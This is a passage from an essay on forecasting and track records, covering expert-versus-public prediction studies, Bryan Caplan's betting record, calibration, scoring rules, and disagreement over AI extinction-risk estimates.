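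More than half of the public said they relied on intuition, while nearly half of the professors described reasoning step by step. Members of the public who reasoned that way were more accurate than the rest of the public, but less accurate than the professors. Grewenig and colleagues conclude that the professors' advantage came from general forecasting skill rather than knowledge of the topic.

Seeing evidence on a question can help people with no expertise forecast the answer. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to judge which of 27 well-known findings had held up when other researchers repeated the study. They were right 59% of the time. When they also learned how strong the original evidence was, they were right 67% of the time, or on about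 two more of the 27 findings.

This is one of the closest tests of whether studying a question helps, since the extra information was the kind an author gets by reading the original papers. It improved the predictions, though a third of them were still wrong. People who judged by plausibility alone were right 59% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, the researchers concluded that counterintuitive findings were the least likely to replicate, and people can often recognise those without training.

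Readers can now get such forecasts from AI systems too. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science* reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, predicted the overall results of a large behavioural research project about as well as a group of human experts did. Much stronger models have since replaced it. If a reader can get an equally good forecast from a chatbot, the author's forecast is less valuable than it would seem from comparing it with the public's.

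### Forecasting social trends

Igor Grossmann and a large group of colleagues ran two tournaments to test whether social scientists could predict how American society would change in the first year of the pandemic (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023, *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*). In May 2020, 86 teams received 39 months of past data on up to 12 measures, such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and predicted their monthly values for the following year. Six months later, 120 teams, some of them new, received more data and predicted the remaining six months. In the first tournament, 802 members of the public also made predictions from the same data.

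Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than the public, much like the psychologists Hutcherson and colleagues surveyed that spring. The scientists did better on four of the 12 measures, but the evidence of a difference was strong only for life satisfaction. The researchers also tried three simple rules: predicting the historical average, extending a straight line, and adding random changes like those of the past. The scientists clearly beat all three on only one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second.

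Teams were more accurate if a member had published research on the topic, though this explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. Experience in earlier forecasting tournaments also helped, explaining about 1%. Teams that used simple statistical models did better than those that used complicated ones. The teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

Whether the teams used past data mattered more. About half of them relied only on theory or intuition, and in the first tournament these teams did no better than the public. Teams that based their forecasts on past data beat the public by about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate amount. An author who has read the breakfast trials but forecasts from a favourite theory of child nutrition may do no better than if they hadn't read them.

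The two tournaments also test whether new evidence improves forecasts, because some teams forecast the same six months twice. Their average error, relative to that of a simple rule, fell from 2.54 in the first round to 1.99 in the second, when they had data from the start of the pandemic. But teams that updated an old forecast did not do measurably better than teams that joined in the second round, which had the same data but six months' less involvement with the question.

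### The size of the pandemic

Experts were clearly better than the public at predicting the course of the COVID-19 pandemic itself. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*) asked 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, clinicians and other experts, and 2,086 members of the public, to make four predictions about the end of the year. Each person gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

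| Prediction for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges that held the outcome | Public's ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

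The last three outcomes are estimates, since nobody counted every infection. The experts' median was closer on all four questions, and the experts still did better when Recchia and colleagues compared them only with the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test. Knowing how epidemics grow may have helped most with infections, where the typical public forecast was too low by a factor of about 25.

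But the experts' ranges were much too narrow. Well-calibrated ranges would have contained the outcome about 75% of the time, but on average only 44% of theirs did. If their errors followed a bell curve centred on the truth, the ranges should have been about twice as wide. The factor of two is only a rough guide, because the study covered one pandemic and volunteers the researchers found through social media. An author in a similar position should still give a wider range than feels natural.

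*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises three earlier studies that compared people's epidemic forecasts with those of statistical models, one on flu in the United States and two on COVID-19 in Europe. People tended to predict cases over the next few weeks more accurately than the models did. In the two COVID-19 studies, combined model forecasts of deaths were more accurate than people's combined forecasts, even when the researchers counted only self-declared experts. Deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which a model can use, while the number of cases can change suddenly when a government closes schools.

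### Specialists and skilled forecasters on AI risk

Tetlock's later work suggested that some people are good at forecasting whatever the subject. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says his tournaments for American intelligence agencies showed that it was possible to find and develop such talent. DellaVigna and Pope found something similar on a small scale. They picked out the best fifth of students by the accuracy of their forecasts for some incentives, and this group beat the academics by 15% on the others.

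The extinction forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor discussed came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the median AI expert in the tournament put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%. The ratio between the two groups' medians was even larger for extinction.

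The two groups disagreed about more than how soon powerful AI would arrive. After the tournament, some of them forecast again on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

Events may never show which group was right. The superforecasters gave a probability of 97.87% that the century would end without an AI catastrophe, and the experts gave 88%. If no catastrophe occurs, the result would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.11, while a catastrophe would favour the experts by a factor of nearly six.

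The organisers tried to avoid the long wait for outcomes by rewarding participants who could predict what others would say. Superforecasters did better at this, and in both groups those who did best gave lower estimates of the risk. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community whose members had often discussed forecasts together.

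The forecasts also date from October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and either group might answer differently now. Still, the tournament shows that well-informed people can disagree widely even after several months of study and argument, with prizes for good reasoning. A reader who sees only one participant's forecast wouldn't know about that disagreement.

### When study should help

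Weather forecasters and expert bridge players are among the best calibrated professionals psychologists have studied. Gardner and Tetlock attribute this to making explicit predictions and revising them after quick, clear feedback. A forecaster who predicts rain every day sees 730 outcomes in two years, while the breakfast author will wait that long for one. DellaVigna and Pope cite research showing that taxi drivers also make better decisions as they gain experience, and that teachers improve steadily over their first few years.

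Feedback is useful only if the patterns it reveals continue. A rule that predicts more of the same does well in quiet years but fails at a turning point, when a good forecast would be most valuable. Experts may do no better than such a rule. By 2011, American intelligence analysts had often reported that conditions in Tunisia and Egypt could produce unrest, but those conditions had existed for decades. The analysts understood the causes well but couldn't predict when revolutions would begin, because they had no way to know that one fruit seller's suicidal protest would set them off.

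Geologists have learned a great deal about earthquakes and can estimate how often a region will have a large one, but they can't say when the next will come. An author who has studied such a subject should be willing to state how often an event happens but reluctant to predict when the next one will occur.

To improve a forecast, study also has to turn up evidence about the outcome. In the German experiment, Grewenig and colleagues told some members of the public that 78% of respondents to a similar survey in 2019 had supported higher school spending. Anyone who repeated that figure would have missed the true answer by one point, while the professors, who knew far more economics, missed it by 12. Most people evidently didn't repeat the figure, because the public's average prediction rose only from 47% to 53%, about a fifth of the way to 78%.

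For the breakfast author, the equivalent of the 2019 survey would be a list of earlier large trials of school programmes that had looked promising in small studies. The share of those trials that found a gain might be a better starting point for a forecast than the dozen breakfast studies.

### Knowing the evidence and predicting the next result

An author can learn a great deal about breakfasts without learning much about what the trial will find. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the author's reading suggests that breakfast programmes raise scores by 1 point on average. Three things make the trial's result uncertain:

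- The author may be wrong about the average, with a standard deviation of 1 point.
- Some programmes work better than others, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.
- The trial will measure its own programme imperfectly, with a standard deviation of 1 point.

If these are independent and follow bell curves, the standard deviation of the trial's result is

√(1² + 1.5² + 1²) = 2.06 points.

The chance that the result is above zero is then 69%.

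Now suppose the author keeps reading until no doubt remains about the average. The standard deviation falls to √(1.5² + 1²) = 1.80 points. The author's confidence that breakfasts help on average rises from 84% to complete certainty, but the chance of winning the bet, which requires a result above zero, rises by only two percentage points, to 71%.

The terms of the bet matter much more. If "finds a gain" means a statistically significant gain, the trial has to measure an effect of about 2 points. The chance of that is 32%, and knowing the average exactly would lower it only to 30%. An author who has read the research on breakfasts thoroughly but hasn't checked how the trial will report its results could easily state 70% when the right number is below a third.

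Reading would help more if it covered the schools in the trial. If the author knew that breakfasts would add 2 points in those schools, measurement error would be the only uncertainty left, and the chance of a result above zero would be 98%. Nobody will know the effect in advance, but an author can find out whether the pupils there already eat breakfast at home, which could improve the forecast more than reading a thirteenth small study from somewhere else.

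## Whether a record of bets shows who is reliable

Readers can't easily tell how much an author's reading has improved a forecast, but they could check how the author's earlier forecasts turned out. Advocates of betting expect a scored record of these forecasts to show readers whom to believe. It can, but only if the record includes many predictions and readers know how hard the questions were, since a long run of wins may show mainly that the author chose easy bets.

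### What one bet teaches

Suppose a reader comes across an author who bets at even odds. The reader thinks the author is equally likely to be a good judge, who wins 70% of such bets, or a guesser, who wins 50%. If the author wins the first bet, the chance that they are a good judge rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 58%.

If the author loses, it falls to 38%. Neither result gives the reader much reason to treat the next article differently.

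Each win multiplies the odds that the author is a good judge by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each loss multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A good judge can expect seven wins and three losses from ten bets, which together multiply the odds by about 2.3. At that rate it takes about 36 bets to reach odds of 20 to 1. The breakfast author has to wait two years for a trial, so they would need about 72 years if they made one bet at a time.

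Authors can build a record much faster by publishing many probabilities at once. A commenter on Econlib (2021) suggested that Caplan make 50 or 100 predictions for the coming year, give each a probability and report the results, as the blogger Scott Alexander does. After 100 independent predictions like those in the example, the odds in favour of a good judge would typically exceed 3,000 to 1.

Readers can learn more from a single bet if the two sides hold very different credences. *I Win My Long-Term Unemployment Bet with Tyler* (Caplan, 2016) describes a bet in which Tyler Cowen would owe Caplan $10 if American unemployment fell below 5% before September 2033, and Caplan would owe Cowen $1 otherwise. The unemployment rate reached 4.9% in January 2016. To expect a profit, Cowen had to be more than 91% sure that the rate would not fall below 5%. If he put the chance of a fall at 9% and Caplan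 put it at 95%, the result multiplied the odds in favour of Caplan's view by more than ten. But Cowen may not have worked out his credence so carefully with only $10 at stake. Caplan concedes that someone who loses a bet at long odds may have been wrong only to offer those odds.

### Fourteen wins out of fourteen

By June 2017, Caplan had won all 14 of his completed bets. *What a Bet Shows*, published on Bet On It, argues that one win proves little but anyone with a record like his "almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment". He compares a betting record to a tennis ranking, which luck alone can't explain.

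If the only alternative is guessing, 14 straight wins are strong evidence that an author has good judgement. They multiply the odds that the author is right 70% of the time, rather than 50%, by 1.4¹⁴, or about 111. But a person with ordinary judgement would do better than a coin on many of these questions. If each event had an 85% chance, anyone who bet that they would all happen would win all 14 bets about 10% of the time.

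Caplan's bets varied widely in difficulty. In 2007 he bet $200 against $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next American president, according to a list in Caplan (2010). Winning that bet is almost no evidence about his judgement. A later list on Econlib (2016) includes a $100 bet at even odds that petrol would cost no more than $3.00 a gallon, in 2008 dollars, in the first week of 2018. Petrol was expensive when he made the bet, and Scott Sumner thinks he might have lost if fracking had not increased the supply of oil.

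In January 2020, Sumner wrote on Econlib that Caplan's betting record, then 20 wins and no losses, was extraordinary. A person guessing coin tosses would get 20 in a row right less than once in a million attempts. But Sumner would have expected about 16 wins, because Caplan had usually taken the more sensible side. If Caplan had an 80% chance of winning each bet and the bets were independent, his chance of winning all 20 would be about 1%. So either Caplan was lucky or he could see that the bets were safer than Sumner thought.

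At least one of Caplan's wins was lucky. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 2020. After Britain voted to leave in June 2016, Caplan (2016) wrote of his opponent, Mark Steyn, "I now think he will win". Britain left one month after the deadline, so Caplan won. The list of bets shows this as an ordinary win, although he had stopped expecting to win. If he had published a new probability after the referendum, readers could have scored that too.

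Caplan also chose his opponents. In Statistical Modeling's *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, Andrew Gelman suggests that Caplan's skill lies in deciding which bets to take. In Gelman's account, people bring Caplan strong, unrealistic opinions, and he turns these into bets he will probably win. One commenter on the post pointed out that Caplan has never said how many bets he turned down. The Bettor's Oath limits his choice by obliging him to defend his public statements, but it doesn't require him to say anything about hard questions.

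Caplan gives a similar explanation in *Why I Think I Win My Bets*. He says he starts from long-run averages, ignores the latest news and looks for people who exaggerate. Before betting against Cowen, he looked at all the American unemployment figures since 1948 and assumed that the future would resemble the past. This is a skill, and readers who tend to believe alarming predictions could learn from it. But winning this way is weaker evidence of how he would do on questions someone else picked.

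### The market as an opponent

Cowen thinks beating individuals is the wrong test. On Econlib, Caplan sums up Cowen's objection as "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" Someone who knows more than other people should be able to make a fortune in financial markets, where well-informed opponents risk far more than $100.

Caplan answers that markets put no price on most of the questions intellectuals argue about, and that a person can understand the economy and still lose money on shares. He imagines learning in March 2020 exactly what would happen to every country's output, unemployment and coronavirus deaths. With that knowledge, he would have expected share prices to fall by at least two-thirds and stay there, but by August they had almost fully recovered. He admits that his own contest is easier than the race to become a billionaire, because most people who could beat him don't know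 it exists.

Caplan's other reply, that market odds may already match his view, is a concession, because if they do, readers can get the same forecast from the market. Suppose a market gives an event an 85% chance and he finds someone, "a sucker" in one commenter's words, who will bet $100 against it at even odds. He can expect to gain $70 using only the market's forecast.

The value of Caplan's record therefore depends on what other sources the reader could rely on. A reader choosing between Caplan and the pundits he bets against learns a lot from it, but one who can look up a market price learns very little, because Caplan hasn't shown that his forecasts are more accurate than the market's. There is no market on the breakfast trial, so the head teacher has to choose among authors, and a record like Caplan's would help her do that.

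### The record since 2020

Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* reports that Caplan had won 24 bets in a row by early 2023. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) still listed no losses, though it quotes his 2020 prediction that he would almost surely lose one eventually.

Two open bets look likely to end Bryan Caplan's run of wins. In one, made in 2014, he bet the economist Yoram Bauman that the average global temperature in 2015–2029 would be no more than 0.05°C above the average for 2000–2014. According to Stand Up Economist's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet with Bryan Caplan* (2026), Caplan can now win only if the last four years average about 1.24°C cooler than the first 11. Bauman gave him odds of 3 to 1, so Caplan needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average.

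The other bet is with Matthew Barnett, who researches trends in AI. After ChatGPT got a D on Caplan's labour economics exam, Barnett bet that by January 2029 an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent exams. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised. Three months later, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him and put his chance of winning at 10% to 15%. AI models have improved greatly since then, so even that estimate now looks too high.

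Two losses would leave Caplan with 24 wins out of 26, which would still favour the 70% judge over the guesser by more than 1,000 to 1. But he made both bets expecting the future to look like the past, which is also how he won most of the others. A commenter who had worked at a hedge fund warned that bets on the status quo tend to bring small, steady gains until one large loss. Caplan wouldn't lose much money, but he would be wrong on questions where something had changed, which is when a reader most needs a good forecast.

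*The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a newer kind of record that doesn't depend on wagers, a public database that uses AI to find and score tens of thousands of predictions. Tabarrok was surprised to rank first among individuals. Caplan was more accurate but had made fewer predictions, while Cowen had made many more and was only somewhat less accurate. The ranking uses the Wilson score, which adjusts accuracy for the number of predictions, usually by taking the lower end of a 95% range for a person's true accuracy. By that method, 14 correct predictions out of 14 score 78%, and 180 out of 200 score 85%.

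The Wilson score does not account for how hard the predictions were, so an author could raise it by predicting things everyone expects. Tabarrok also warns that the AI sometimes counts a remark about current events as a prediction. Comparing authors who gave probabilities on the same questions would be fairer.

### What the winner was right about

After losing the unemployment bet, Cowen admitted that he had focused too much on the unemployment rate and too little on other measures. In Marginal Revolution's *The employment to population ratio, revisited* (2016), he pointed out that the share of people in work had not fully recovered and that wages were weak. He still thought something lasting had changed in the labour market. He also complained that betting locks people into positions, makes the result about their relative status and puts the winner in a mood to celebrate. He felt that in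 a way he had won, because only he had explained what he got wrong.

Caplan replied on Econlib that a lost bet should reduce confidence in both the loser's theory and the loser's judgement, even if it proves neither wrong. That is reasonable, but the two reductions needn't be equal. Cowen was badly wrong about the unemployment rate. The bet didn't test how well that rate measures the health of the labour market, so it doesn't show whether he was wrong about that too.

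Sometimes both sides of a bet know in advance that they could agree on who won and still disagree about what the result shows. *Bet with Bryan Caplan* (Quiggin, 2009) describes a $100 bet on whether average unemployment in 15 European countries would exceed the American rate by at least 1.5 percentage points over ten years. Quiggin viewed it as a bet on unemployment and imprisonment combined, because the difference in imprisonment rates was about the same size, while Caplan wanted to leave prisons out of it.

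Events that neither side considered can also decide a bet. In *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan*, Henderson (2022) recalls a bet on college enrolment, which he had expected to fall because of cost and new ways to earn credentials. He writes that if he had won, it would have been because colleges stopped teaching in person during the pandemic. A reader looking only at the record would then have given him credit for his theory.

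In the best-known wager between scholars, the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich in 1980 that a set of metals would become cheaper over the next ten years. The bet was meant to test Ehrlich's fear that a growing population would run short of resources. Simon won, but a boom or a recession moves the prices of many metals together, so several metals over one decade provide little more evidence than one metal would.

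Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later proposed 15 further wagers, which Simon refused. One commenter on Bet On It objected to saying that either man had "won" or "lost" bets that nobody accepted. Another thought that Ehrlich would gladly have accepted an expected loss of $10,000 for a 10% chance to avoid being remembered as the man Simon beat. If so, his offers are weak evidence of how confident he was in his predictions. One proposal apparently concerned the gap between the richest and poorest tenth of humanity. A commenter quoted a remark that this gap was likely to widen anyway unless progress was remarkably even, so Ehrlich could have won that bet without being right about scarcity.

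### Correctly predicting a crash

A correct prediction of something rare impresses people, but it can be a sign of poor judgement. Suppose a financial crash happens in 5% of years. A careful author predicts one in only 2% of years and is right half the time. A reckless author predicts one in 40% of years, at random, and is right 5% of the time. Over a long period their records would look like this:

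| Per 100 years | Careful author | Reckless author |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes predicted | 2 | 40 |
| Correct predictions | 1 | 2 |
| False alarms | 1 | 38 |
| Share of the 5 crashes predicted | 20% | 40% |

When a crash comes, the reckless author is twice as likely to have predicted it. If a reader started out thinking an author was equally likely to be either kind, and knows only that the author predicted the latest crash, the reader should now think the author has a two-in-three chance of being reckless. That author's next warning is probably worth much less than the last one seemed to be.

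The false alarms would correct this impression, but readers have to look for them. A newspaper that introduces someone as the economist who predicted the crash rarely lists the years when the same economist predicted a crash that didn't happen. Stating probabilities would also help. An author who gives a crash a 15% chance in a year when others say 5% has given a useful warning, and loses little on the Brier score if there is no crash.

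### How readers score a forecast that fails

Many readers treat a forecast of 70% as a prediction that the event will happen, and call it wrong if it doesn't. A commenter on Statistical Modeling had a friend who vowed after the 2016 American election never to trust Nate Silver again. Silver's site had given Donald Trump roughly a 25% chance of winning. When the commenter pointed this out, she replied that a 75% chance that Trump would lose was "like a sure thing".

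A failed forecast is some evidence against a forecaster, but her reaction was excessive. One lost bet lowered the chance that the author was a good judge from 50% to 38%, and one failed forecast made at 70% confidence should lower it about as much, not to nearly zero.

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested how outcomes affect trust. They asked 258 Canadian and American adults to imagine that a financial adviser had told them how likely a company's shares were to rise substantially. The adviser said "likely", "unlikely", "about a 70% chance" or "about a 20% chance". Participants then read that they had followed the forecast and become richer or poorer. They rated the adviser's accuracy, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved and how much they would trust the adviser in future. A second experiment, with 601 people, used 25%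 and 75% instead.

In both experiments, advisers scored about three points lower, on questions with eleven-point scales, when the less likely outcome occurred. The choice between words and numbers mattered only for low probabilities:

| Forecast | Shares rise | Shares don't rise |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely", or 20% to 25% | Number more credible | Word more credible |
| "Likely", or 70% to 75% | No clear difference | No clear difference |

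Earlier experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, which Collins and Mandel summarise, found that when an improbable event happened, forecasters who had given a number kept more credibility than those who had written "unlikely". This held for both a single figure (20%) and a range (10% to 30%). But the experiments covered only cases where the less likely outcome occurred, so they made numbers seem safer in general than they are.

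Collins and Mandel explain the pattern by what each phrase draws attention to. "Unlikely" suggests that the shares won't rise and that the listener shouldn't buy them. "A 20% chance of rising" mentions only the rise, so the recommendation is less clear and people give the adviser less credit or blame for the result. Whichever way the trial turns out, the breakfast author should therefore have about the same credibility after writing "70%" as after writing "likely". A sceptic who writes "unlikely" risks more of their reputation than one who writes "20%".

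The ratings depended on whether the advice seemed to have worked out, and once Collins and Mandel controlled for that, the gap between the stated probability and the outcome made no further difference. But in the second experiment every numerical forecast was either 25 or 75 percentage points from the outcome, so the experiment couldn't show whether readers judge a forecaster more harshly for a failed 90% forecast than for a failed 60% one. Participants also saw only one forecast each, and earlier experiments on confident advisers suggest that people do take confidence into account once they have seen several errors.

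The experiment gives authors another reason to print the number. On average, participants who saw only the word took "unlikely" to mean 48% and "likely" to mean 63%. If an author writes "unlikely" and means 20%, readers may not be able to score the forecast properly.

### Overestimates of rare risks

Even careful scoring has trouble with very small probabilities. The log score, a common alternative to the Brier score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores only 0.01 worse than one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance.

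In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate how many forecasts it would take to notice that a forecaster overestimates very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%. They differ on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point.

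The first forecaster's average advantage is therefore tiny, on the order of 0.01² on the log score and 0.01³ on the Brier score. Luck affects each individual score far more. Its effect on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number needed to detect the advantage is proportional to one over the advantage squared. That is about 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million, for the log score and 1/0.01⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster's habit of overestimating rare risks.

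The calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would get identical scores on 99% of them, and luck on those would cancel out. About a hundred thousand questions would then be enough with either score. If all of these questions were about events with a chance below 1%, about a thousand would be enough.

Larger errors are easier to catch. A forecaster who gives each of 300 independent disasters a 1% chance should expect about three to happen. If those estimates are right, there is only a 5% chance that none will happen, but if the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will. An insurer with hundreds of similar policies could run this check, but nobody can run it on human extinction. A forecaster who passed it on floods might still be wrong about AI.

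The log score severely penalizes giving a low probability to an event that then happens, and the penalty is infinite if the stated probability was zero. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to choose a number near the top of their range. The best choice is actually the average of the probabilities they consider possible, which can still be surprisingly high. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% should state about 1%.

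### Questions that nobody can score

A track record can include only questions that have been settled. Hurford, for example, could at best support his 30% for fruit flies by pointing to his record on other subjects. Readers would then have to judge whether skill at forecasting, say, elections carries over to questions about insect minds.

Readers can learn little about an author's reliability from a bet on the end of the world. In such a bet, the optimist pays first, as Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. He gave Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 2030. Caplan had made a bet on the same terms in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to destroy humanity. These bets can add wins to Caplan's record but not losses, since nobody would be left to record them. A win would also be weak evidence that he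 is reliable, because even someone who put the risk at 10% would give him a 90% chance of winning.

Forecasters often avoid this problem by asking a nearer question with a clear answer. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined matching as scoring well enough on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with this estimate, but thought the definition was so easy to meet that the answer would mean little for policy.
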